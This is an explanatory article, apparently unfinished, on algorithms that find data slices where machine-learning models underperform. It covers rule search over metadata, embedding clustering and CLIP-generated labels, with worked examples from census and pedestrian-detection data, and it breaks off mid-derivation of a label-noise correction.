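# Automatic discovery of weak data slices in machine-learning models

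## What a weak slice is and why average scores hide it

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its average score on a test set, such as the share of images it classifies correctly. That average can be high even when the model repeatedly fails on one kind of input. A growing number of algorithms search for such kinds of input automatically. Developers and auditors use the results to decide what data to collect next and where not to deploy a system yet.

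Suppose a test set for a pedestrian detector contains 10,000 pedestrians, and 200 of them (2%) wear dark clothing at night. The detector finds 60% of those 200 and 95% of everyone else. It misses 80 people in the small group and 490 in the large one, so its overall score is 94.3%, only 0.7 points lower than if it had found 95% of both groups. In general, a weak group lowers the average by its share of the data multiplied by the gap in accuracy between it and the rest, here 0.02 × 35 points. If the detector missed all 200, it would still score 93.1%.

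The same thing happens with real data. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tested a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. The average was 0.35 for all 30,000 people and 0.56 for the roughly 400 with doctorates. Leaving out those 400 would lower the overall average by only about 0.003.

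### Definitions

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as photos taken at night or patients over 80. "Subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" mean much the same thing. A slice's support is the number of examples in it. A weak slice (also called an "error slice", "blindspot" or "systematic weakness") is one on which the model's error rate is clearly higher than on the full dataset. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a model's results on a dataset and returns candidate weak slices.

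Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, put the condition formally. Let f be the model, X an input, Y its correct label, and ℓ a loss that measures how wrong the model's output is. Write S = 1 for inputs that belong to the slice. The slice is weak if

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

that is, if the expected loss inside the slice exceeds the expected loss overall by more than a margin ε. For the pedestrian detector, count each miss as a loss of 1 and each detection as 0. The left side is then 0.40 and the overall loss is 0.057, so the dark-clothing slice is weak for any margin below 0.343.

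The mathematics does not fix ε. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) required a drop of ten points in accuracy, while *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its definition with a drop of twenty. Papers also differ on the comparison group. *DOMINO* compares the slice with the rest of the data. For a slice that makes up a share p of the data, the gap to the whole is (1 − p) times the gap to the rest. When p is 2%, the two gaps are close (34.3 points against 35), but when p is 50%, the gap to the whole is half the gap to the rest.

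The expectations in the formula are taken over every input the model might receive, but an analyst has only a finite sample. With an overall miss rate of 5.7%, about 11% of randomly drawn groups of ten pedestrians would contain two or more misses, so each would look like a slice with an error rate of at least 20%. A search that tries thousands of small groups will therefore find many that satisfy the inequality by chance.

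### Why high error is not enough

The inequality alone has a trivial solution, the set of all 570 missed pedestrians. Its error rate is 100%, the highest possible. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) makes this point and adds that such a set carries no information beyond the list of known failures. Because membership depends only on the outcome, nobody can tell whether a new pedestrian belongs to the set until the detector has found or missed that pedestrian.

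Slice discovery therefore also requires coherence, the degree to which the members of a slice share one property that a person can recognise. "Pedestrians in dark clothing at night" is coherent, and an observer can apply the description to a new image without running the detector. In Yu and colleagues' formulation, the algorithm should return a slice that is as coherent as possible among those whose error exceeds a threshold.

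Coherence is harder to achieve and to measure than a high error rate. The Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that, in evaluations, early methods often returned slices that matched no concept an expert in the field would understand. Error rates can be calculated directly from the test results, but Yu and colleagues found no proper measure of coherence that worked without slices labelled in advance. They proposed one based on how closely a slice's members neighbour one another.

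### The usual steps

Most methods fit into one sequence of work, though many papers cover only part of it.

1. The analyst runs the model on data that played no part in its training and records where it was wrong. Deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors left there reveal little about how the model will fare on new inputs.
2. The analyst gives each example a description that a program can compare with others.
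3. An algorithm searches or clusters these descriptions for groups with high error, and ranks the groups.
4. A person or a language model puts the common property into words. The result is a hypothesis, a statement that the model underperforms on all inputs of a stated kind.
5. The analyst checks the hypothesis on new examples that fit the wording. These can come from a holdout set, meaning data kept out of the search and used only to check what the search found.
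6. Somebody acts on the result, for instance by collecting more data of that kind or by restricting where the system runs.

According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a study of medical images, a typical slice discovery method embeds the data, sometimes reduces the number of dimensions, clusters the data, and ranks the clusters by a performance measure. These operations cover steps two and three of the list. The fifth step is easy to skip because a well-sorted group of pictures looks convincing. Suppose an algorithm returns twenty photos of missed stop signs, and eighteen of them show snow. The model may still detect most snowy stop signs, because the algorithm was searching for errors and may have left out several hundred that the model detected correctly. Johnson and colleagues note that a description can fit most images in a slice even when the model does not underperform on the full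 set of images that fit it.

### Metadata and embeddings

The second step largely determines what a method can find. One option is to use metadata, the recorded attributes of an example, such as time of day, degree of occlusion or patient age, rather than the image or text itself. A slice is then a rule over attributes ("night and dark clothing"), and the rule also describes the slice. Chung and colleagues preferred rules to clusters because the members of a cluster may resemble one another overall yet have attributes too mixed to summarise.

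A rule can only use attributes that somebody recorded. In the standard example, models trained to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays can learn to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and then often miss patients who do not have one yet. Many X-ray datasets do not record drains, so a search over their metadata cannot return "collapsed lung without a drain". Researchers call it hidden stratification when a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses on which the model performs very differently.

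Some attributes are available only as approximations. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which driving slices to test, used a language model to suggest safety-relevant slices and then tried to build them from simple image statistics and detector outputs. It dropped the slice on interactions at crosswalks because those signals could not identify it reliably, and it advises readers to treat the slices built from detector outputs as proxies. Other conditions are hard to describe with any list of attributes. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that object detectors often fail because of how things relate to each other, and that a set of independent tags captures these relations badly.

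The other option is to use an embedding, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an example, with similar examples close together. Nobody has to think of the relevant attribute beforehand. If X-rays without drains have similar embeddings, a clustering algorithm can group them even though no column records drains. The algorithm will not form this group if the network does not represent the drain, or represents it only weakly compared with other differences.

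The result is a set of examples with no stated meaning. Gannamaneni and colleagues object that closeness in an embedding only loosely ensures coherence, so developers may not know which new data would fix the weakness. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), argues that the extra step of interpreting the examples hinders systematic evaluation and can introduce further errors.

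The two approaches have become more similar since vision-language models appeared. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, can score how well a phrase fits an image. Analysts can use the scores to fill in unrecorded attributes or to look for words that fit a cluster, but in both cases the model's mistakes carry over into the result.

### Why an analyst needs a condition with a name

Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that tests a new object detector for a self-driving car and gets back groups of dash-cam photos. The company cannot decide what to do from the photos alone, but with a description such as "the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy environments", it can gather more data in snowy regions or delay the roll-out there. If the description is wrong, the company wastes effort on a group that was never weak, and the attempted repair may make the model worse on other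 groups.

Naming a weak slice also lets people judge whether the weakness matters to them. When the Stanford AI Lab searched for weak slices in an ordinary image classifier, the groups it found included photos of car interiors and photos of race cars. The lab's researchers remark that a self-driving company may not care much about errors on car interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care a great deal about errors on race cars.

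Some slice names are too shallow to guide a repair. A language model may do badly on questions about tax law because it lacks legal knowledge, or because such questions often need several steps of arithmetic. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing with a common mechanism. If that mechanism is arithmetic, the tax topic is incidental, and the same failures would also occur in questions about mortgages. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a subgroup's high error rate may result from careless grouping rather than a systematic failure mode.

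Safety engineering has a stricter demand for nameable conditions, because a system's permitted use is itself a list of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give an ODD for a motion planner. It covers German motorways with an asphalt or concrete surface, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and speeds up to 130 km/h, and it excludes pedestrians and bicycles. An engineer can compare "weak on wet concrete at night" with such a list, but can't do the same with an unnamed cluster of images. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore want to search along the dimensions of the ODD, although this would miss a weakness along a dimension that the experts forgot.

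The second term from this field is the triggering condition. The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle is broken, for example because the system cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that sets off such a hazardous reaction. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists unusual road users, weather and light glare among its examples.

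A weak slice is a statistical fact about one model on one dataset, so it does not by itself establish a triggering condition, which is a claim about what causes a vehicle to behave dangerously. If pedestrians in dark clothing often appear under poor street lighting in the data, the lighting may be causing the detector to miss them. A missed detection may also do no harm if radar picks up the pedestrian. Engineers can treat a named weak slice as a candidate triggering condition and investigate it further. What they find affects their estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures have been taken.

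### A short chronology

The search for unusual subgroups is older than the concern with model errors. In the 1990s researchers in data mining, among them Klösgen with his system EXPLORA (1996) and Wrobel (1997), worked on what they called subgroup discovery. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's entry *Subgroup Discovery* (2010) defines the task as finding the groups in a population that are as large as possible and most unusual with respect to some property of interest. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives the general form of the score that such methods maximise:

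q = n^α · f

Here n is the number of members in the group, f measures how far the group's statistics depart from those of the whole dataset, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the group's size counts. If the property of interest is a model's error, subgroup discovery becomes a search for weak slices. Wrobel also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Gannamaneni and colleagues. Work on the original problem continues, most recently with *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026).

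In 2018 Chung and colleagues described Slice Finder, which searches recorded attributes for rules that single out a model's errors. The chest-drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention in 2019 to subclasses that no attribute records. From 2020, methods such as GEORGE and later Spotlight searched embeddings for weak slices, but users had to work out what the members of each slice had in common. Domino, published by Eyuboglu and colleagues in 2022, uses an embedding shared by images and text, so it can propose a description of each slice.

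Later methods often start from conditions described in words. Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose conditions under which a detector might fail, then test whether errors become more frequent as images fit a condition more closely. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) criticise relying on a second model for explanations, because that model has no access to how the tested model reached its output. Their method groups errors by the named concepts that the tested model got wrong, so it works only on models built to predict such concepts before they predict a label.

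## Searching recorded attributes for rules that predict errors

When every test example has recorded attributes, finding weak slices means searching a table. Each row is one example. Most columns hold attributes, such as time of day or degree of occlusion, and one column holds the model's error, for instance 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The rule "night AND occluded" selects the rows that meet both conditions, and the mean of the error column over those rows is the slice's error rate.

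*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 16 loan applications. The model predicts 13 of them correctly (81%). Its accuracy is 100% for the seven women and 67% for the nine men. It is 50% for the four men aged 30 to 50, and also 50% for the four European men. Two men belong to both groups, because one example can satisfy many rules.

A database can produce such a table with one grouping query, but the number of possible rules grows quickly. Nine two-valued attributes allow 18 rules with one condition. Their 36 pairs each allow four combinations of values, which adds 144 rules, for a total of 162. Gannamaneni and colleagues faced that number in a test on synthetic data. Rules with three conditions add 672, and there are 19,682 rules of any length. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) point out in *Divisi* that 100 two-valued attributes allow over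 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

### Testing short rules first

Slice Finder, the system by Chung and colleagues, starts with all rules of one condition and lengthens them only where necessary. For each rule it computes an effect size, which compares the losses inside the slice with those in the rest of the data:

φ = √2 · (ψ_S − ψ_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

Here ψ_S and ψ_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses. If the two variances are equal, φ is the difference in average loss measured in standard deviations.

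The user chooses a threshold T. Slice Finder takes each rule whose effect size reaches T and tests it for significance, to guard against differences that arise by chance. It reports the rules that pass and never extends them. It adds one more condition to rules that fail either check, then repeats the process until it has found as many slices as the user asked for. The results list shorter rules first and, among rules of equal length, larger slices first, but the definition sets no minimum size.

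Chung and colleagues give these figures for their census model, which predicts income:

| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
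| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because the effect size also depends on the loss of everyone outside the slice. Men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22, while professionals are compared with people in all other occupations, whose loss is about 0.33.

None of these slices reaches an effect size of 0.4, the threshold the researchers used when they compared search strategies. The top five slices they list from the same data are married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463, 0.52), wives (1,406, 0.46), and people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94, 0.87) or $4,386 (67, 0.94).

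Slice Finder never adds conditions to a rule it has reported, so it would not check married people with doctorates, even if the model failed on nearly all of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that this can make it miss the slices with the largest errors.

Slice Finder can also use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. A tree puts each example in only one slice, so it can miss a weak slice that overlaps another. On the census data, the tree also produced a slice of seven people that took four conditions to describe. Chung and colleagues compared the two strategies by planting weak slices in synthetic data, flipping each label in them with 50% probability. The search over all rules recovered the planted slices more accurately than the tree.

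### Combining size and error in one score

Chung and colleagues considered ranking slices by a weighted sum of size and loss, but they rejected the idea because users would find the weight hard to set. Sagadeeva and Boehm chose a weighted score anyway, because they considered it simpler and more intuitive in practice:

score(S) = a(e_S/e − 1) − (1 − a)(n/|S| − 1)

Here e_S is the slice's error rate, e the overall error rate, n the number of examples in the dataset and |S| the slice's support. A higher error rate raises the score and a smaller support lowers it. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two effects. The whole dataset scores 0. SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest scores above 0, for a K chosen by the user.

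Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and an overall error rate of 5%. Slice A has 500 examples and an error rate of 20%. Slice B has 50 examples and an error rate of 60%. For A, e_S/e − 1 is 3 and n/|S| − 1 is 19, so with a = 0.95 the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.90. For B, the two terms are 11 and 199, so the score is 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 199 = 0.50.

| Slice | Support | Error rate | Score at a = 0.95 | Score at a = 0.99 |
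| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 20% | 1.90 | 2.78 |
| B | 50 | 60% | 0.50 | 8.90 |

The order changes at a weight of about 0.957, just above the 0.95 that Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments. The data don't determine the right weight, so the analyst has to decide whether 100 errors among 500 examples matter more than 30 errors among 50.

The weight also limits how rare a weakness can be. Let s be a slice's share of all the model's errors, which is 20% for A and 6% for B. Then e_S/e = s · n/|S|, so when a is above 0.5, a slice can score above 0 only if s > (1 − a)/a. A slice must contain more than about 5.3% of all errors at a = 0.95, and more than about 1% at a = 0.99. At a = 0.5 no slice can score above 0, because it would have to contain more errors than the model made.

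It is therefore worth checking the default settings. By default, SliceLine also requires a slice to contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 examples. In the example, the minimum is 100, so slice B would never appear, whatever the weight. SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, a public Python implementation of the method, has a minimum of 10 examples but a default weight of 0.6. At that weight, a slice can score above 0 only if it contains more than two thirds of all errors, and both A and B score below 0.

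### Skipping rules that cannot qualify

Adding a condition to a rule never adds examples to the slice, so the support and the number of errors cannot increase, although the error rate can. If only 80 images show fog and the minimum support is 100, the search can skip every rule that contains "fog". Methods for finding products that shoppers often buy together have long relied on this property.

Errors give a similar bound. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 examples show rain, and the model makes 10 of its 500 errors on them. Any longer rule that includes "rain" covers at most those 10 errors, or 2% of the total. At a = 0.95 such a rule cannot score above 0, so there is no need to compute its error rate. SliceLine combines the two bounds. For each new rule, SliceLine finds the smallest support and the smallest error count among the shorter rules contained in it, then calculates the highest score they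 allow. It drops the rule if that score is not above 0 or cannot beat the current top K. The final ranking is exact because this removes only rules that could not have appeared in it.

SliceLine evaluates the remaining rules using matrix multiplication. One matrix has a row for each example and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 where the example has that value. A second matrix marks each rule's conditions in the same way. Their product counts how many of each rule's conditions each example meets. An example belongs to the slice for "night AND occluded" if its count for that rule is 2. Counting each slice's members and adding up their errors gives the support and error rate of many rules at once.

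Sagadeeva and Boehm ran the method on 192 million rows of Criteo advertising data with 75.6 million possible single conditions. Only 209 of these met the minimum support. The search evaluated 13,248 rules with six conditions and finished in about 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Pruning works less well when attributes are strongly correlated, because rules with many conditions can still cover many rows. On two such datasets, they had to stop after three or four conditions, and the ranking was exact only up to that length.

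### Subgroup discovery and frequent patterns

Classical subgroup discovery involves the same trade-off between size and severity. If the property of interest is the error rate, the usual score for a subgroup is |S|^α · (e_S − e). With α = 1, slice A scores 75 and slice B scores 27.5. With α = 0.5, A scores 3.35 and B scores 3.89, so B ranks higher.

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, avoid this weight. Their method, DivExplorer, uses frequent-pattern mining to find the rules whose support exceeds a threshold, and measures how far each slice departs from the whole dataset. They call this departure the divergence. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) defines it through an outcome function o, which either gives an example a number or excludes it:

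Δ(S) = E[o(x) | x in S] − E[o(x) | x in the dataset]

Both averages leave out the excluded examples, so the method can be used for more than overall accuracy. To study false alarms, for example, an analyst excludes all examples whose true label is positive, then sets o to 1 for each negative example that the model labels positive and to 0 for each one that it labels correctly. The analyst must still choose the support threshold, which determines which rare conditions the search can return.

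DivExplorer also divides a rule's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each condition adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose the error rate is 5 points above average at night, 3 points above for occluded pedestrians, and 20 points above for both together. "Night" adds 5 points if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 11 points, and occlusion gets the other 9. Each share is much larger than that condition's effect alone because the detector mainly has trouble with the combination.

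### Measures that do not average over examples

An error rate is an average over examples, so a program can compute it by adding up a column of errors and dividing by the number of examples. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure in medicine and lending, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Because AUC depends on pairs of examples, it cannot be computed by averaging a separate AUC value for each example.

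*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for slices on which the AUC is lower than on the full dataset. The AUC alone gives little basis for skipping rules, because if a slice contains one positive example that scores below a negative one, a longer rule might select only that pair and have an AUC of 0. SubROC can therefore multiply the drop in AUC by weights for the slice's size and for the balance between positives and negatives. A slice with few positives or few negatives has no large and balanced subset, so the search can skip many of the longer rules that would narrow it further. With both weights set to 1, skipping rules made the AUC search 2 to 8 times faster on four larger datasets but doubled the running time on a dataset of 690 credit applications.

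The weights also change which slices the search returns. On a set of 48,842 census records, an unweighted search returned five slices with an average of 27 people, and none passed a significance test on separate data. With the weights and a penalty for redundant rules, 77 of the top 100 slices passed. The best five of those averaged 6,492 people, more than half of the subset searched, and the AUC on these slices was only 0.06 below the overall value. Slices that large are of little help in finding a condition that affects 2% of the data.

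SubROC did better on a small weakness planted by the researchers. They reversed the model's scores for a random subgroup of 54 people, which lowered the AUC there from 0.90 to 0.10. With the weights, the top-ranked slices largely matched this subgroup, but the unweighted search missed it. When the researchers repeated the test with two other ranking measures, no slice in the results overlapped the subgroup by even 10%. The test used only one planted subgroup, so it shows that SubROC can find a small weakness but not how often it will.

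### Interactive search

An analyst often wants to change the criteria after seeing the first results, and an exhaustive search may be too slow for that. Divisi, the tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, searches approximately to save time. By default it samples 100 rows and considers only rules that at least one of those rows satisfies. For each sampled row, it scores each condition that the row meets and keeps the best 50. It then extends these rules with other conditions that the row meets, up to a total of three conditions per rule.

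A slice that covers 1% of the data has a 63% chance of containing at least one of 100 random rows, and a slice that covers 5% has a 99% chance, however large the dataset is. Sampling only from the model's errors raises these chances for weak slices. The pedestrians in dark clothing from the earlier example make up 2% of the data but 14% of the misses, so 100 sampled misses would almost certainly include one of them. The search can still discard the right rule early if neither of its conditions has a high error rate on its own and many other conditions score higher.

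On Yelp reviews with 2,000 attributes, Divisi was up to 100 times faster than a search modelled on Slice Finder, while a version of DivExplorer's approach ran out of memory. Sivaraman and colleagues also applied Divisi to prompts for language models, using 5,000 groups of related words as attributes. For prompts that mentioned both law enforcement and laws, two alternative answers were both unsafe 84% of the time. Switching off one condition at a time gave a rate of 80% with the words about law enforcement alone and 52% with the words about laws alone, so the words about law enforcement accounted for most of the combined rate.

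Thirteen data scientists tried Divisi on data from a survey of airline passengers. Several had expected delays or baggage handling to stand out as reasons for dissatisfaction and were surprised to see other attributes instead. Five wondered whether some attributes were in the rules by chance or through spurious correlation, which Divisi gave them no direct way to check.

### Many rules for one weakness

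Several slices in a ranked list can describe the same weakness. Three of the top five slices in Slice Finder's census results are married people, husbands and wives. The husbands and wives add up to 13,869 people, nearly as many as the 14,065 married people, so the three slices probably describe one weakness. Gannamaneni and colleagues found a similar overlap when they ran SliceLine on human-labelled attributes of celebrity photos to find out when an image classifier failed to recognise a person. All of the top six rules included "wearing a hat". One added "female" and had an error rate of 69%. Others added "no goatee" or "not bald", which are true of most people and so are of little use to a developer.

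Most remedies compare a rule with shorter versions of itself. SubROC subtracts from a rule's score the best score of any shorter rule it contains. PyPI's *DivExplorer* page describes an option that removes a rule if a shorter version has almost the same divergence. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* contains a case where this would help. Among law students, white women with high test scores and high college grades were the group whose first-year grades were furthest above the average, with a divergence of 0.4115. The divergence was 0.4063 without the condition on sex and 0.4025 for the equivalent group of men. Of these three rules, only the one that omits sex would remain with a threshold of 0.01.

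This does not help with "married" and "husband", because neither rule is a shorter version of the other. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) distinguishes a pattern's description from the examples it covers. Two patterns can have no words in common and still cover nearly the same people. An analyst has to compare the examples they cover to detect this. Divisi draws a map of the examples for this purpose, and one participant in the study used it to reduce five slices to three that covered the same passengers.

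### Cut-offs and missing columns

Rules need discrete values, so continuous attributes have to be divided into ranges first. Sagadeeva and Boehm used ten intervals of equal width for each attribute in their experiments. Slice Finder can instead use intervals that contain equal numbers of examples. Either choice can understate a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians between 45 and 55 metres away and 5% at other distances. If the intervals run from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60 metres, and pedestrians are evenly spread, each interval has a miss rate of 17.5%.

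Very narrow ranges cause the opposite problem. Slice Finder's slices for capital gains of exactly $3,103 and $4,386 don't show whether the model also fails at $3,200. A decision tree learns its own cut-offs, but it can fit them to a handful of cases. One condition for the tree's slice of seven people was a capital gain between $7,298 and $8,614.

Changing the score or cut-off cannot make up for a missing attribute, and people tend to choose attributes they already suspect. An expert interviewed by Sivaraman and colleagues had worked with medical records containing thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team included only the codes that earlier literature had linked to disparities, so its analysis could not reveal a disparity tied to any other code.

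Models can fill in some missing columns, though they make errors too. Without the right column, a search may still find a weakness through a related attribute, but the result can mislead. Suppose the pedestrian dataset records night but not clothing, and 1,000 of its 10,000 pedestrians appear at night, including the 200 in dark clothing. The detector misses 80 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so the search returns "night" with a miss rate of 12%. If a team then collected more night images in the same proportions, 80% of the pedestrians in them would not be in dark clothing, and the detector already finds 95% of such pedestrians.

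## Generating missing attributes for images and finding weak conditions in pedestrian detectors

Driving datasets usually record where each pedestrian is in an image, because developers need that to train a detector. They seldom record the person's age or clothing, or whether the person appears blurred, although an ODD may name such conditions. Labelling a large dataset by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use vision-language models to fill in the missing attributes. The generated labels contain many mistakes, which distort the detector's measured error rate on each slice and the ranking of the slices.

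### Labelling a pedestrian with CLIP

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. To use CLIP as a labeller, an analyst writes a phrase for each possible value of an attribute, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". CLIP scores how similar each phrase's embedding is to the image's. The softmax function then converts the scaled scores into shares that add up to 1. If the scaled scores were 25 for "young" and 23 for "old", the shares would be 88% and 12%, and the label would be "young".

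Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, used CLIP to label attributes of pedestrians. They cropped a square around each pedestrian, because CLIP resizes its input to a square and would otherwise distort the person's proportions. They also used several phrases for each value, replacing "person" with "man", "woman", "guy" or "lady". CLIP's developers had averaged the embeddings of such phrases before comparing them with the image. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead applied softmax to the individual phrases and then averaged, which gives more weight to the phrases that fit the image best. In a photo of a woman, for example, the phrases with "woman" and "lady" largely determine whether the label is "young" or "old".

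CLIP recognised age, gender and skin colour well in portraits of celebrities but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who are often poorly lit, partly hidden or in unusual poses. The method also forces CLIP to choose from the phrases it is given, so if the only options are "bright clothing" and "dark clothing", it will assign one even to a person whose clothes are hidden behind a parked car.

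### Letting a language model propose the attributes

CLIP can only choose among values that somebody has written down. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) generates these values using ChatGPT and another vision-language model, BLIP. The user asks ChatGPT a question such as "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?", and ChatGPT returns names such as hair colour and age. HiBug then asks BLIP for the hair colour or age in representative images from the dataset. The answers become the list of permitted values, and BLIP assigns one of them to every image.

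HiBug can then group the images that have the same value for every attribute and calculate each group's accuracy. This needs only one pass through the data. With 20,000 images and 4,536 possible combinations of values, it took about a second, but each combination had only four or five images on average.

The researchers tested HiBug on image classifiers with known faults. In 457 cases, a classifier's output depended on an irrelevant feature, such as gender. HiBug found the right attribute in 85% of these cases and the right value in 73%. In another 99 cases, the classifier had very few training examples of some subclass. HiBug named the subclass or something narrower, such as "latte" for "coffee", in 81% of them.

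The researchers also checked whether slices stayed weak on new images. They took slices with an accuracy at least 20 points below the model's average and collected new images that matched the slices' descriptions. On these images, the gap was 24 points for a retail product classifier, but only 10 points each for a lipstick detector and a classifier that sorted ImageNet photos into ten classes. In the last two tasks, the gap was about half the 20-point minimum used to select the slices. Small groups picked for low accuracy tend to score closer to the average on new data, because their low scores are partly due to bad luck.

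HiBug's attributes were often inconsistent. For a system that estimates people's poses, the permitted ages included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. Nearly all the attributes described the person rather than the surroundings. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), also known as DebugAgent, prompts a GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It gives the model pairs of images to compare, and also asks which features are likely to cause errors in the task, for instance by hiding part of an object. The model then chooses a consistent list of values, including "not visible" where an attribute may not apply, and labels all attributes of an image in one query. A query takes about six seconds, and labelling 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 queries running in parallel.

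HiBug2 searches for rules much as SliceLine does, but prunes only by size, discarding rules that match fewer than ten images. At the end it removes a rule if the model performs better on that rule's slice than on the slice for a shorter version of the rule, since the extra condition doesn't help explain the errors. For rules with four conditions, the search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination against the data.

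Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to four detectors of cars and pedestrians on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A slice counted as weak if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the overall average. With three conditions per rule, the search returned 4,808 weak slices for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the detector with the fewest. The test data had only 2,481 images, so many of these slices must describe the same failures in different words.

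The four detectors had similar weaknesses. On average, two detectors shared 86% of the slices in their worst tenth, compared with 31% for three classifiers tested on photos of bears. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly fail on scenes that are inherently difficult, while a classifier's failures depend more on its training data. If they are right, switching to another detector would not remove most of the weak conditions. But the comparison covers only one driving dataset, and three of the four detectors had been pretrained on the same collection of images.

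HiBug2 can also predict possible weak slices that the test data do not contain. One method replaces a value in a known weak slice with the most similar value of the same attribute, as measured by CLIP. On 40 slices proposed this way, YOLOv8's performance was 64.6% below its average. The drop was only 18.0% on slices that GPT proposed from general knowledge, without seeing any results. The detector's known failures were thus a better guide to new weak slices than general ideas about what makes detection hard.

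### The Systematic Weakness Detector

HiBug and HiBug2 use a language model to choose which conditions to search. Gannamaneni and colleagues take the conditions from the ODD instead. Their method, the Systematic Weakness Detector, starts with a dataset, a list of attributes and the results of the model under test. For pedestrians, it works as follows.

1. The analyst crops every pedestrian from the images, pads each crop to a square and removes the smallest ones.
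2. CLIP labels each crop for age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. Attributes that the dataset already records, such as occlusion in one of the three driving datasets, go into the table unchanged.
3. The analyst compares the model's output for each pedestrian with the true position and records an error if the IoU is below a threshold.
4. People check 60 crops for each value of each attribute. The share of correct labels is an estimate of the label's precision.
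5. SliceLine searches the table for rules of up to two conditions, using the error rates as observed.
6. SliceLine searches again, this time with error rates corrected for wrong labels.
7. The program merges the two lists, removes duplicates and slices for which the correction is unreliable, and ranks the rest by SliceLine's score.

In most of the experiments, a slice also needed an error rate at least 1.5 times the average. Five attributes with two values each require only 600 manual checks, however many pedestrians the dataset contains. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose CLIP over a GPT model because it needs less computing power.

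### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and CLIP labels 200 of them as wearing dark clothing. The detector misses 40 of these 200 and 80 of the other 800, so the observed error rates are 0.20 and 0.10. A manual check shows that 70% of the people labelled "dark" really wear dark clothing and 95% of the others do not. Both groups therefore include mislabelled people, which makes the observed error rates closer together than the true ones.

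Let S mean that a person really wears dark clothing, C that CLIP assigned this label, and e that the detector made an error. Write p_C for the precision of the label "dark" (0.70) and p_notC for the precision of the opposite label (0.95). Now assume independence, meaning that the detector is equally likely to miss a person in dark clothing whether or not CLIP labelled that person correctly, and that the same holds for everyone else. The observed rates are then weighted averages of the true ones:

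p(e|C) = p_C · p(e|S) + (1 − p_C) · p(e|notS)

p(e|notC) = (1 − p_notC) · p(e|S) + p_notC · p(e|notS)

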